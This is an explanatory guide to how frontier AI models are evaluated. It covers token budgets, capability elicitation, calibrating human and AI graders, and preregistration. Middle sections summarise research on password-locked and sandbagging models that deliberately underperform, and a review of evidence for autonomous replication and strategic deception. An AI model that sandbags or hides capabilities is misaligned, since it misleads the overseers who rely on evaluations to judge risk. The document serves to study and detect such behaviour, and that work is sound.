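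McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five outside cybersecurity, they raised the limits to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, replaced older parts of long runs with summaries, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. They measured the remaining growth at the largest budget as

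$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where *y* is the score in percentage points. They treated anything under one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. If the network-attack score rose from 27 to 30 per cent when the evaluator last doubled the budget, *g* would be 3/0.301, or about 10, so 12 out of 40 would be a lower bound on what the model can do.

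The benefit of a larger token budget varied widely between benchmarks. On 71 similar flag-finding hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000. Raising the budget from the usual level to the largest added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. It added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

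AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, gives a larger figure for the two software benchmarks, a rise of about 25 per cent between one and ten million tokens. The figures differ largely because McFadyen and colleagues counted only the gain beyond the highest budgets in common use, which were already about 7 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. No single budget is therefore enough for every evaluation, and evaluators have to find where performance plateaus on their own tasks.

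A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most like a real attack. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens they succeed as often on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. Newer models also gained more than older ones from larger budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for its successor.

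A flat curve can be misleading too. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns or a timeout can produce a plateau that has nothing to do with ability. The evaluator should check why the failed runs ended, because a run that hit a limit doesn't show that the model was stuck.

Generous limits can also overstate a capability. In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task with a right-or-wrong score as solved if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each was correct, and 9 without it. The appropriate condition depends on the threat. An intruder can tell whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's advice on an experiment may not learn that the advice was wrong until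 the experiment fails.

### Tuning without spoiling the test

Evaluators can trust a failure to find a capability only if they have tried hard to elicit it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist its researchers use. They set a baseline, specify the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and prevent data leakage from the final test into the tuning stage. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record attempts that made no difference, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

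NAAIMES recommends tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest, which applies the rule against leakage. The full version of this split, which NAAIMES credits to AISI's protocol, also sets aside a few exploratory tasks on which the evaluator reads the model's work by hand. With 40 network tasks, an evaluator could use 3 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 9 for the reported result.

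Nine tasks are very few for a negative claim. If the model failed all nine, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 28 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). NAAIMES calls its percentages a starting point and notes that the absolute size of each set is what usually matters. Keeping the tuning tasks separate from the reported tasks matters less for a failure than for a success, because tuning on the reported tasks tends to raise the score and so cannot explain a score of zero. An evaluator with few tasks could reasonably tune on all of them and disclose this. If the model still failed every task, it would have failed under favourable conditions, but a partial score would be useless for estimating performance on new tasks.

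AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its more intuitive elements as evolving norms. It also cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times. Two evaluators could follow the same checklist and still differ in how much of a model's ability they bring out, so a negative result depends partly on who ran the evaluation.

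### Models with a capability hidden on purpose

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built some. They fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password is the ceiling. The researchers then tried to raise the score without using the password. The share recovered is

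$$\frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

If a model scores 20 per cent when locked, 70 with the password and 60 after elicitation, the elicitation method has recovered 40 of the 50 points hidden by the lock, or 80 per cent.

Greenblatt and colleagues concentrated on further training as the means of elicitation, and the result depended heavily on what they had to train with.

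| Material for elicitation | Result |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of tasks with long answers, such as code or mathematics | A single one often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Recovering most of it took a few hundred |
| Reference explanations of why a piece of code is wrong | Performance improved but never reached the ceiling |
| Demonstrations by a weaker model | Performance exceeded the weaker model's but was often far below the ceiling |
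| No demonstrations, only a signal for correct answers | Often recovered most of it, but failed if the locked model's answers were too poor to learn from |
| Demonstrations from a field in which the model was not locked | Not very effective |

Training worked best when the evaluator already had good solutions. It was less reliable when the model's hidden ability exceeded the ability of whoever wrote the demonstrations, which could happen with a model more skilled than the available experts. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions from an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous skills.

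Later experiments used the same idea to study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that prompting did not reliably restore performance, while training on one correct demonstration of the evaluated task restored it fully in every underperforming model. Training on demonstrations of other tasks did not. Training also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been. This is a serious problem for detecting deception but a smaller one for measuring what a model can do.

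Other researchers have tried to recover hidden abilities by altering a model's internal workings. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested four models that they had told to underperform. Switching off a few internal components raised the suppressed scores more than switching off the same number at random did on average. It lowered the models' honest scores by at most 1.25 points. Information about these components also improved existing elicitation methods, both those that change only the prompt and those that train the model.

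*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that another method that changes a model's internal workings did as well as fine-tuning across eleven locked models. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports full recovery in three models under two kinds of lock. Outside evaluators often lack the access needed for internal methods or further training. Those who can only send prompts should not assume that they will match the recovery rates researchers achieved with full access.

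All these models underperformed because researchers had trained or instructed them to. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues also caution that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals. Recovery rates in these experiments are therefore probably higher than they would be for naturally hidden capabilities.

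The share of hidden performance recovered also differs from sensitivity, which the evaluator has to estimate by counting how many known positives score above the danger threshold. Suppose the evaluator calls a capability dangerous above a score of 50 per cent. In the example above, recovering 80 per cent of the hidden performance brings the score to 60, and the evaluator detects the danger. Recovering half brings it to only 45, and the evaluator reports that the model is safe.

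### How much a negative result is worth

Sensitivity determines how far a negative result should lower anyone's estimate that the capability is present. Specificity, the share of models without the capability that the evaluation correctly passes over, matters too. If *p* is the probability before the test, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model has the capability despite a negative result:

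$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)c}$$

If 300 of 1,000 models have the capability, an evaluation with 95 per cent specificity correctly gives negative results for 665 of the 700 models without it. If sensitivity is 60 per cent, 120 of the capable models also test negative, so 120 of 785 negative results are wrong, or about 15 per cent. If sensitivity is 95 per cent, only 15 of 680 are wrong, or about 2 per cent. Specificity has much less influence here. With sensitivity at 60 per cent, lowering specificity to 80 per cent raises the share of negative results that are wrong only from about 15 to about 18 per cent.

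| Probability before the test | After a negative result, sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 74% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| 60% | 39% | 29% | 7% |

The starting probability is a judgement, based for example on how earlier models scored and how fast models are improving. As this probability rises from one generation to the next, the same negative result from the same evaluation is less reassuring.

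The middle column shows what an evaluator can claim after testing ten known positives and detecting all ten. This result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that sensitivity is above about 74 per cent, because an evaluation with a sensitivity of 74 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the evaluation detects only nine, the bound drops to about 61 per cent. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is above 95 per cent, the evaluator would need to test 59 known positives and miss none.

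Few evaluators will have that many positives, and the calculation assumes that they are independent and typical of the models the evaluation is meant to catch, so ten locked copies of one model do not count as ten. Taylor and colleagues made both underperforming models in their final game from the same base model, and they decline to give any statistical guarantee. Even if a method succeeded on all eleven models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, which come from three lineages, the bound would be only 76 per cent.

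Trying several elicitation methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each detect 60 per cent of capable models would together detect 84 per cent if their failures were independent. But if both fail whenever the provider has cut the context short, the second adds nothing in those cases.

### When no known positive exists

For some capabilities, evaluators have no model that is known to have them and no accepted measure to compare with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. The properties include autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running), strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). The review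 used the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but left out criterion validity, because no gold-standard measures of these properties exist.

Three of the reviewers independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity and settled differences by majority vote. No study achieved high external validity, under which the reviewers included whether the elicitation was adequate. They rated the evidence for most of the properties "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the property but has serious limitations. The label is not a probability, so it can't be entered into the formula above.

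Only one study, Phuong et al. (2025), met the review's threshold for a strong judgement. It found that models failed tests of situational awareness, and the reviewers rated both the construct and the content validity of those tests as reasonable. Their rules require a reasonable score on only two of the three kinds of validity, so the study qualified even though its external validity called for caution. That rule is questionable for a negative finding, because inadequate elicitation alone could cause the failure. Across all the studies, the reviewers reached a weaker verdict on situational awareness ("weakly implausible"), and it was the only verdict whose direction changed under stricter or looser scoring.

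The reviewers called autonomous replication "speculative" because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. One sound demonstration would show that a particular model can replicate itself, whereas a failure would settle the question only if the test would have detected the ability. Neither study settled it, because the positive one did not demonstrate the whole process from start to finish and the negative one tested its component tasks. The review also covers only systems released up to mid-2025, so its negative findings do not carry over to the much stronger models that followed.

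Without models known to have the capability, evaluators can only guess at an evaluation's sensitivity. If the starting probability that a model has the capability is 30 per cent and sensitivity could be anywhere from 40 to 95 per cent, the probability after a negative result lies between 2 and 21 per cent. If the evaluation could never detect the capability, a negative result would leave the probability almost unchanged, at about 31 per cent.

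Evaluators can narrow this range by testing components of the capability that some models are known to have. Perhaps no known model can replicate itself across the internet, but some can rent a server or install software on it, so evaluators can check that their set-up detects those skills. They can also lock a harmless skill of similar difficulty and see whether their elicitation recovers it. And they can limit the claim to what they tested, for instance that the model failed to rent a server in 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each, in a set-up where a model known to have this skill succeeded.

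A model's failure on one component rules out the whole capability only if the capability requires that component. For example, a model that cannot rent a server might still break into one. To rule out such alternatives, evaluators need knowledge of how attacks work, which no positive control can provide.

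## How are human and AI graders calibrated?

If the network-attack evaluation also requires the model to write attack plans, a fixed rule can't score them. Experts can read a few hundred plans but rarely tens of thousands, so evaluators use another language model for most of the grading, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Calibrating this AI grader means finding out how often its grades match those of qualified people and how much its errors change the score.

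### Building the reference

Calibration starts with a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The question "Would this plan work?" leaves too much to the grader's judgment. Under a better rubric, a plan passes only if it names a real weakness in the described network, puts the steps in a workable order and assumes no access that the attacker lacks. NAAIMES recommends writing rubrics with experts in the field, and says that evaluators may have to refine them after seeing early outputs, recording each change. The length of the scale can also affect how well human and AI scores agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored 150 items on each of three scales, and their scores agreed best with the AI scores on the scale from 0 to 5.

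Next, at least two qualified people label a sample of outputs. The sample should resemble the outputs the AI grader will mark, with the same mix of models, tasks, and strong and weak answers. The labellers work independently, because anyone who sees the AI grader's verdict first may defer to it. *Tiny Moves* (2026) hid every label from the other raters and gave the humans the exact prompt the AI grader received.

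The evaluator decides in advance how to settle disagreements between experts, for example by discussion, a third expert or a majority vote. The choice affects the reference. In *Tiny Moves*, an error counted as present only if both humans had flagged it, so an AI grader that caught an error only one of them had noticed would be marked as raising a false alarm. The original labels are worth keeping along with the settled ones because they show which items the experts found hard.

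The AI grader then marks labelled items that nobody used while writing its prompt, for the same reason that evaluators separate the tasks they tune on from the tasks they report. The evaluator reports the grader's sensitivity and specificity on these held-out items, and measures them again when the model under test, the rubric or the grader changes. AI tools that scan transcripts for cheating need the same checks.

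Human graders who mark at volume need checking too, because they tire and their standards shift. Educational testing programmes mix essays whose scores are already agreed in with the rest, and evaluators can do the same with attack plans. These hidden test items should look like the others and include near misses, such as a plan that fails only at its last step. If a grader falls below the agreed level of accuracy, the evaluator retrains them and has someone regrade everything they graded since they last met it. A few test items give only a rough estimate of accuracy, however. A grader who gets 18 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 70 to 97 per cent.

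### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 plans.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 80 | 8 |
| **Grader A fails** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, which sounds good. But A passes 88 per cent of the plans and B passes 87 per cent, so they would agree often even if neither had read a word. By chance alone, both would pass a plan 0.88 × 0.87 of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.13 of the time, for a total of about 78 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders have filled:

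$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.31$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The weakness is easy to see in the table: at least one grader failed 20 of the plans, and they agreed on only 5 of those.

Kappa can be much higher at almost the same raw agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, reports 86.7 per cent agreement between its AI grader and six human annotators, with a kappa of 0.71. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 54 per cent, so the annotators must have used the two labels much more evenly. For more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

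Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, so an AI grader that misses dangerous plans can have the same kappa as one that flags harmless ones. Missing dangerous plans is much worse in a safety evaluation, so evaluators also need sensitivity and specificity.

### How closely AI graders match people

A kappa between an AI grader and a human is hard to interpret without the kappa between two humans on the same task. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several AI graders judged whether each rubric criterion was present in responses to 101 professional tasks. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels.

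| Source | What the graders decided | Kappa, AI and human | Kappa, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Whether a response meets a rubric criterion | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What the model does with its claim after a challenge | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response commits a named violation | 0.71 | 0.76 |

In all three, the AI grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This supports using an AI grader where human grading would have been acceptable, but it doesn't make the marks accurate, since a kappa between 0.5 and 0.6 leaves a lot of disagreement.

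Short factual answers are much easier to grade. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator checked 50 answers per model for each of three types of question and agreed with the AI grader on 98 to 100 per cent of them. Rating the overall quality of a single response, with nothing to compare it to, is much harder. In a test of twelve AI graders on 5,000 prompts, described in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), graders were inconsistent when they rated the same response repeatedly, and they gave many good and bad responses the same rating.

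The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a breakdown for an AI grader that marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader and the humans both accepted 61.2 per cent of the answers and both rejected 27.1 per cent. The grader rejected 10.8 per cent that the humans accepted, often because an answer was correct but underspecified, and accepted 0.9 per cent that the humans rejected. It therefore accepted 85 per cent of the answers the humans accepted (its sensitivity, 61.2/72.0) and rejected 97 per cent of those they rejected (its specificity, 27.1/28.0). GPT-4o scored 72 per cent by the humans' labels but 62 per cent by the grader's. In an evaluation for dangerous knowledge, a grader this strict would make the model look safer than it is.

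Whether human labellers need to be experts depends on what they are judging. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares expert and lay ratings of AI replies to people who want emotional support, on 60 items. The two experts agreed well on two of the three qualities they rated, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.69. On those two qualities, the average lay rating agreed much less well with the average expert rating, at 0.53 and 0.51, so lay labels would have been a poor substitute for expert ones. On the third quality, called Endorse, agreement was 0.41 between lay raters and experts and only 0.40 between the two experts, so it is unclear whether expertise helped.

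### Correcting the score

Once evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can correct for them. An AI grader flags an output either because the output is harmful and the grader recognises it, or because the output is harmless and the grader makes a mistake. If θ is the true rate of harmful outputs, the observed rate of flags is θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

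$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader with 80 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity flags 5 per cent of outputs as harmful, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6 per cent. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 26 are harmful, and the grader flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 harmless ones, so more than half of its 50 flags are false. When harmful outputs are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones can account for most of the measured rate.

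Grading errors can also make differences between models look smaller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that correctly marks 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones. It overstates true scores below 75 per cent and understates those above. Two models with true scores of 40 and 60 per cent would receive 54 and 66, reducing the gap between them from 20 points to 12.

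Lee and colleagues combine the correction with a confidence interval that accounts for both the number of graded outputs and the number of human labels. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true scores, with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, their 95 per cent interval contained the true score close to 95 per cent of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values where the errors cancelled out. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction reduced the bias for all six models tested.

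Human labels are expensive, and evaluators can use them either to calibrate an AI grader or to grade a random sample of outputs directly. Lee and colleagues derived the conditions under which calibration gives the more precise estimate. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 per cent, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of one half. None of the seven graders they assessed on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. If both figures are 95 per cent, calibration is more precise under their formula only when the true rate is between about 6 and 94 per cent. Many dangerous behaviours occur less often than the lower figure, so having people grade a random sample may be a better use of the same budget.

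### When the correction fails

With few labels, the corrected rate can be almost meaningless. If the evaluator in the example above estimated the 97 per cent specificity from 100 harmless outputs, the 95 per cent interval for that specificity would run from about 92 to 99 per cent. With a true specificity of 99 per cent, the corrected rate of harmful outputs would be about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent it would be zero, and at anything lower it would be negative, which is impossible. In Lee and colleagues' example, when the raw score is 30 per cent, it takes about 200 labels to make the interval around the corrected score narrower than 10 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of graded outputs.

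An AI grader's error rates on one model may not apply to another, because the grader may detect one model's mistakes more reliably than the other's. Collecting more labels on the first model's answers doesn't fix this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined the problem with questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large as one of the graders. Gemma's true score in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

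| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse, and its interval excluded the true value. This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error. When the rates were measured separately for each model's answers, the interval no longer excluded the true value, but it was too wide to use.

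In mathematics the warning signs were weaker. The models were practically tied, J was moderate for both, and the difference between their J values could have been due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points. Fiedler therefore treats these diagnostics as warnings rather than as a test that a grader can pass. He asks evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, to say whether models shared calibration labels, and to weaken their claims when the figures are poor.

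### What prediction-powered inference adds

The last row of Fiedler's table uses a variant of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which NAAIMES also suggests for AI graders. PPI doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It measures the average gap between the AI grader and the experts on a labelled sample, and subtracts that gap from the AI grader's score on everything else:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

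Here *p̂* is the share of the unlabelled outputs that the AI grader passes, *m* is the number of labelled outputs, *Ŷ* is the AI grader's mark and *Y* is the expert's. Suppose an AI grader passes 62 per cent of 5,000 attack plans. On 200 other plans from the same model, it passes 60 per cent and the experts pass 66 per cent. The estimate is 62 + (66 − 60) = 68 per cent.

PPI subtracts an error instead of dividing by J, so a weak grader harms its estimates less. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI's estimates vary less than those of the Rogan–Gladen correction. The variant PPI++ adds a weight that reduces the AI grader's influence when its marks poorly predict the experts'. If the grader is useless, PPI++ relies on the expert labels alone. In the biology comparison, PPI++ at least identified Gemma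 as the better model, but it estimated Gemma's lead at about three times its true size.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because PPI assumes that the labelled outputs are a fair sample of those being scored. Their grader, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity, would give a model whose true score is 50 per cent a score of 60. If only 25 per cent of the labelled answers were correct, the grader would score those answers at 45 per cent, which is 20 points too high. PPI would subtract those 20 points from the model's 60 and give 40 per cent, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 50.

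The choice between PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on how the evaluator obtained the labels. If 2.6 per cent of a model's outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about five harmful ones. That is too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity, so evaluators often add harmful examples from elsewhere. Ordinary PPI can't use such a sample without reweighting it, but the Rogan–Gladen correction can, provided that the grader recognises the added examples as readily as it recognises the tested model's own harmful outputs. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that assumption. When the evaluator can label a random sample of each model's outputs, PPI++ is the safer method.

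### When the grader changes

The next version of an AI grader is a different instrument and can score the same work differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models by having them score the same machine-learning research proposals. The proposals came from conference submissions whose defects reviewers had verified. The newer Qwen was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a small set of test proposals, but the difference mostly disappeared on the larger pool.

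The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was more serious. The new version gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score, and 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent changed. Spot-checking its written comments would not have revealed the problem, because they were still specific to each proposal and the number of defects listed still separated flawed proposals from sound ones. On a set of code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. A calibration therefore holds only for a particular grader on a particular task.

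Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each way a new grader can change scores. If all scores have moved by about the same amount, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the order of items has changed, only rescoring them will make old and new results comparable. If the scores have bunched together, the evaluator should not use the new grader. To tell these cases apart, they propose a check of about 200 calls on items of known quality. However, they set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, and have since tried it on only two other pairs of models.

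Providers can also update a model without telling anyone. If scores then fall, the cause could be a worse system or a stricter grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled items that the AI grader keeps rescoring alongside its ordinary work. Because the items and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from the grader.

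A team that monitors a grader continuously needs a statistical test that stays reliable when repeated. Li found that repeating a 5 per cent significance test after every new score, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed. His alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. If the grader hasn't changed, the bettor's money has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. This method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the grader a stricter prompt, which also lowered the scores of the system under test, the method correctly attributed the lower scores to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

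An anchor set can't reveal every problem. If a new model makes kinds of mistakes that the anchor items don't contain, the grader's marks on the anchors will stay the same while its error rate on the new outputs rises. This is another reason to label a fresh sample whenever the model under test changes.

### Who checks the experts?

All these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is either absent or already resolved. Small errors in these labels can have large effects. Suppose that 26 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and that the experts flag all of them but also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10. A perfect AI grader would flag only 26 of the 36 outputs the experts flagged, so its sensitivity would appear to be only 72 per cent.

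Using a second panel to check the first leaves the second panel unchecked. Evaluators can avoid this problem only by using items whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, they can carry out some of the attack plans on a copy of the network to see which ones work. In *Beyond Case Law*, two authors without specialised legal expertise graded the legal answers and reached a kappa of 0.88, because they had the official answer and the relevant documents.

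Evaluators can also plant the errors themselves. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT the results of a student chemistry experiment and asked it to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. One version was sound, and its figures could be checked by hand. Five others each contained a deliberate error, such as more product than the ingredients could produce. After ChatGPT's first answer, Lavinda told it that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong, without saying what, and then asked for a line-by-line check.

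ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant. One of the two it had missed was an ingredient's volume, given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT had accepted the figure, rearranged the calculation around it and praised the purity of the product. Even after noticing the wrong unit, it kept its old yield of 51.2 per cent instead of correcting it to about 55.5 per cent. Graders therefore need separate marks for spotting an error and repairing it. The sound version of the report is just as useful, because a grader that finds fault with everything would also catch all five errors. ChatGPT kept the correct yield for that version but raised some speculative doubts after being told that something was wrong.

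This demonstrates a method but does not measure a grader's performance. Lavinda ran each case once and coded the answers herself, knowing which case was which. The free web interface did not identify the model. Some of the altered reports changed more than the intended detail, and every conversation followed the same order, so the effect of the remark about the teaching assistant can't be separated from the effect of asking again. Even if the cases were independent, three detections in five cases would be compatible with a detection rate from about 23 to 88 per cent, and one sound report can't establish specificity. Planted errors are also easier to define in chemistry than in a judgement about whether a plan is dangerous, and they may not resemble errors that occur naturally.

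For most open-ended outputs, evaluators still depend on comparing experts with one another, and it is easy to read too much into the comparison. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants each compared the same ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI grader agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed only 58 per cent of the time. If each pair has a right answer and everyone errs independently, those figures imply that the experts are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI grader 95 per cent. But the figures would be the same if the AI grader had only learned the experts' shared taste for, say, confident prose. With only 50 human judgements, the AI grader's true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent. *What Users Cannot See* includes a related warning about comparing an AI grader with the average of two experts.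 Averaging removes some of each person's quirks, so a higher kappa with the average doesn't mean that the AI grader has outperformed the experts.

When experts disagree, the best response depends on the reason, so it helps to have each of them write down a justification before they talk. If they read the rubric differently, the evaluator should rewrite it and have them label new items. If one of them missed a fact, a discussion or a third expert can settle the matter. A majority vote is quicker but discards the reasons. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) compared the AI graders' combined verdict with the majority vote of three experts on 200 items, and the two matched in about 78 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining 22 per cent were mistakes or items on which the experts had split two to one.

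Some items have more than one defensible answer, and forcing experts to choose one can mislead the evaluator about which AI grader is best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that when researchers reduced human ratings to a single correct label, as is usual, they selected a grader that performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected when they allowed for several acceptable ratings. For such items, evaluators can let experts mark every rating they consider reasonable.

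They can also calculate the final result separately from each expert's labels. Suppose one expert's labels imply that 12 per cent of the attack plans would work, and another's imply 20 per cent. If the evaluator set the danger threshold at 30 per cent in advance, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If the threshold is 15 per cent, the conclusion depends on which expert is right, and readers will want to know who the experts are and what they know about attacking networks. STREAM, a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks evaluators to disclose this kind of information.

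## What is verified before a run and what after it?

An evaluator with sound tasks, good elicitation and a calibrated grader can still test the wrong version of a model, lose the records or leave the test network connected to the internet. Checks before the run should prevent such mistakes. After the run, the evaluator checks how the model earned its points and why it missed the others. These checks can raise or lower the score, so the evaluator should decide how to do them before seeing it.

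### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration, which AI evaluators have borrowed from other sciences, means agreeing on a study's aims and method before collecting data. NAAIMES considers it best practice and describes a demanding version, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. To draft the report this early, they have to decide what they would conclude from each possible result before they know which one they will get.

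For the network-attack evaluation, the protocol would state a hypothesis and a decision rule, for example that the evaluator will report a dangerous capability if the model solves at least 15 of the 40 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. A score of 12 would then fall below the threshold, and nobody could reinterpret it after the run.

The protocol also needs rules for attempts in which the run crashes, the model refuses, or the model finds the flag on a website instead of breaking into the machine. For each case, the evaluator decides in advance whether to count the attempt as a failure, discard it or repeat it.

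### Recording and rehearsing the run

The evaluator also has to record exactly what ran. NAAIMES lists the model version, the provider, the commit hash (a code that identifies the exact state of the evaluation software) and all settings, including prompts and scoring rules. It also advises tagging each log with its purpose. If a team ran the evaluation three times and scored 9, 12 and 16, tags attached before each run would show which one was meant to count.

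The log should cover the grader as well as the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper, recommends keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the submission. Without the input, a reader who sees a failing grade for an attack plan can't tell whether the grader received the whole plan or only the first page.

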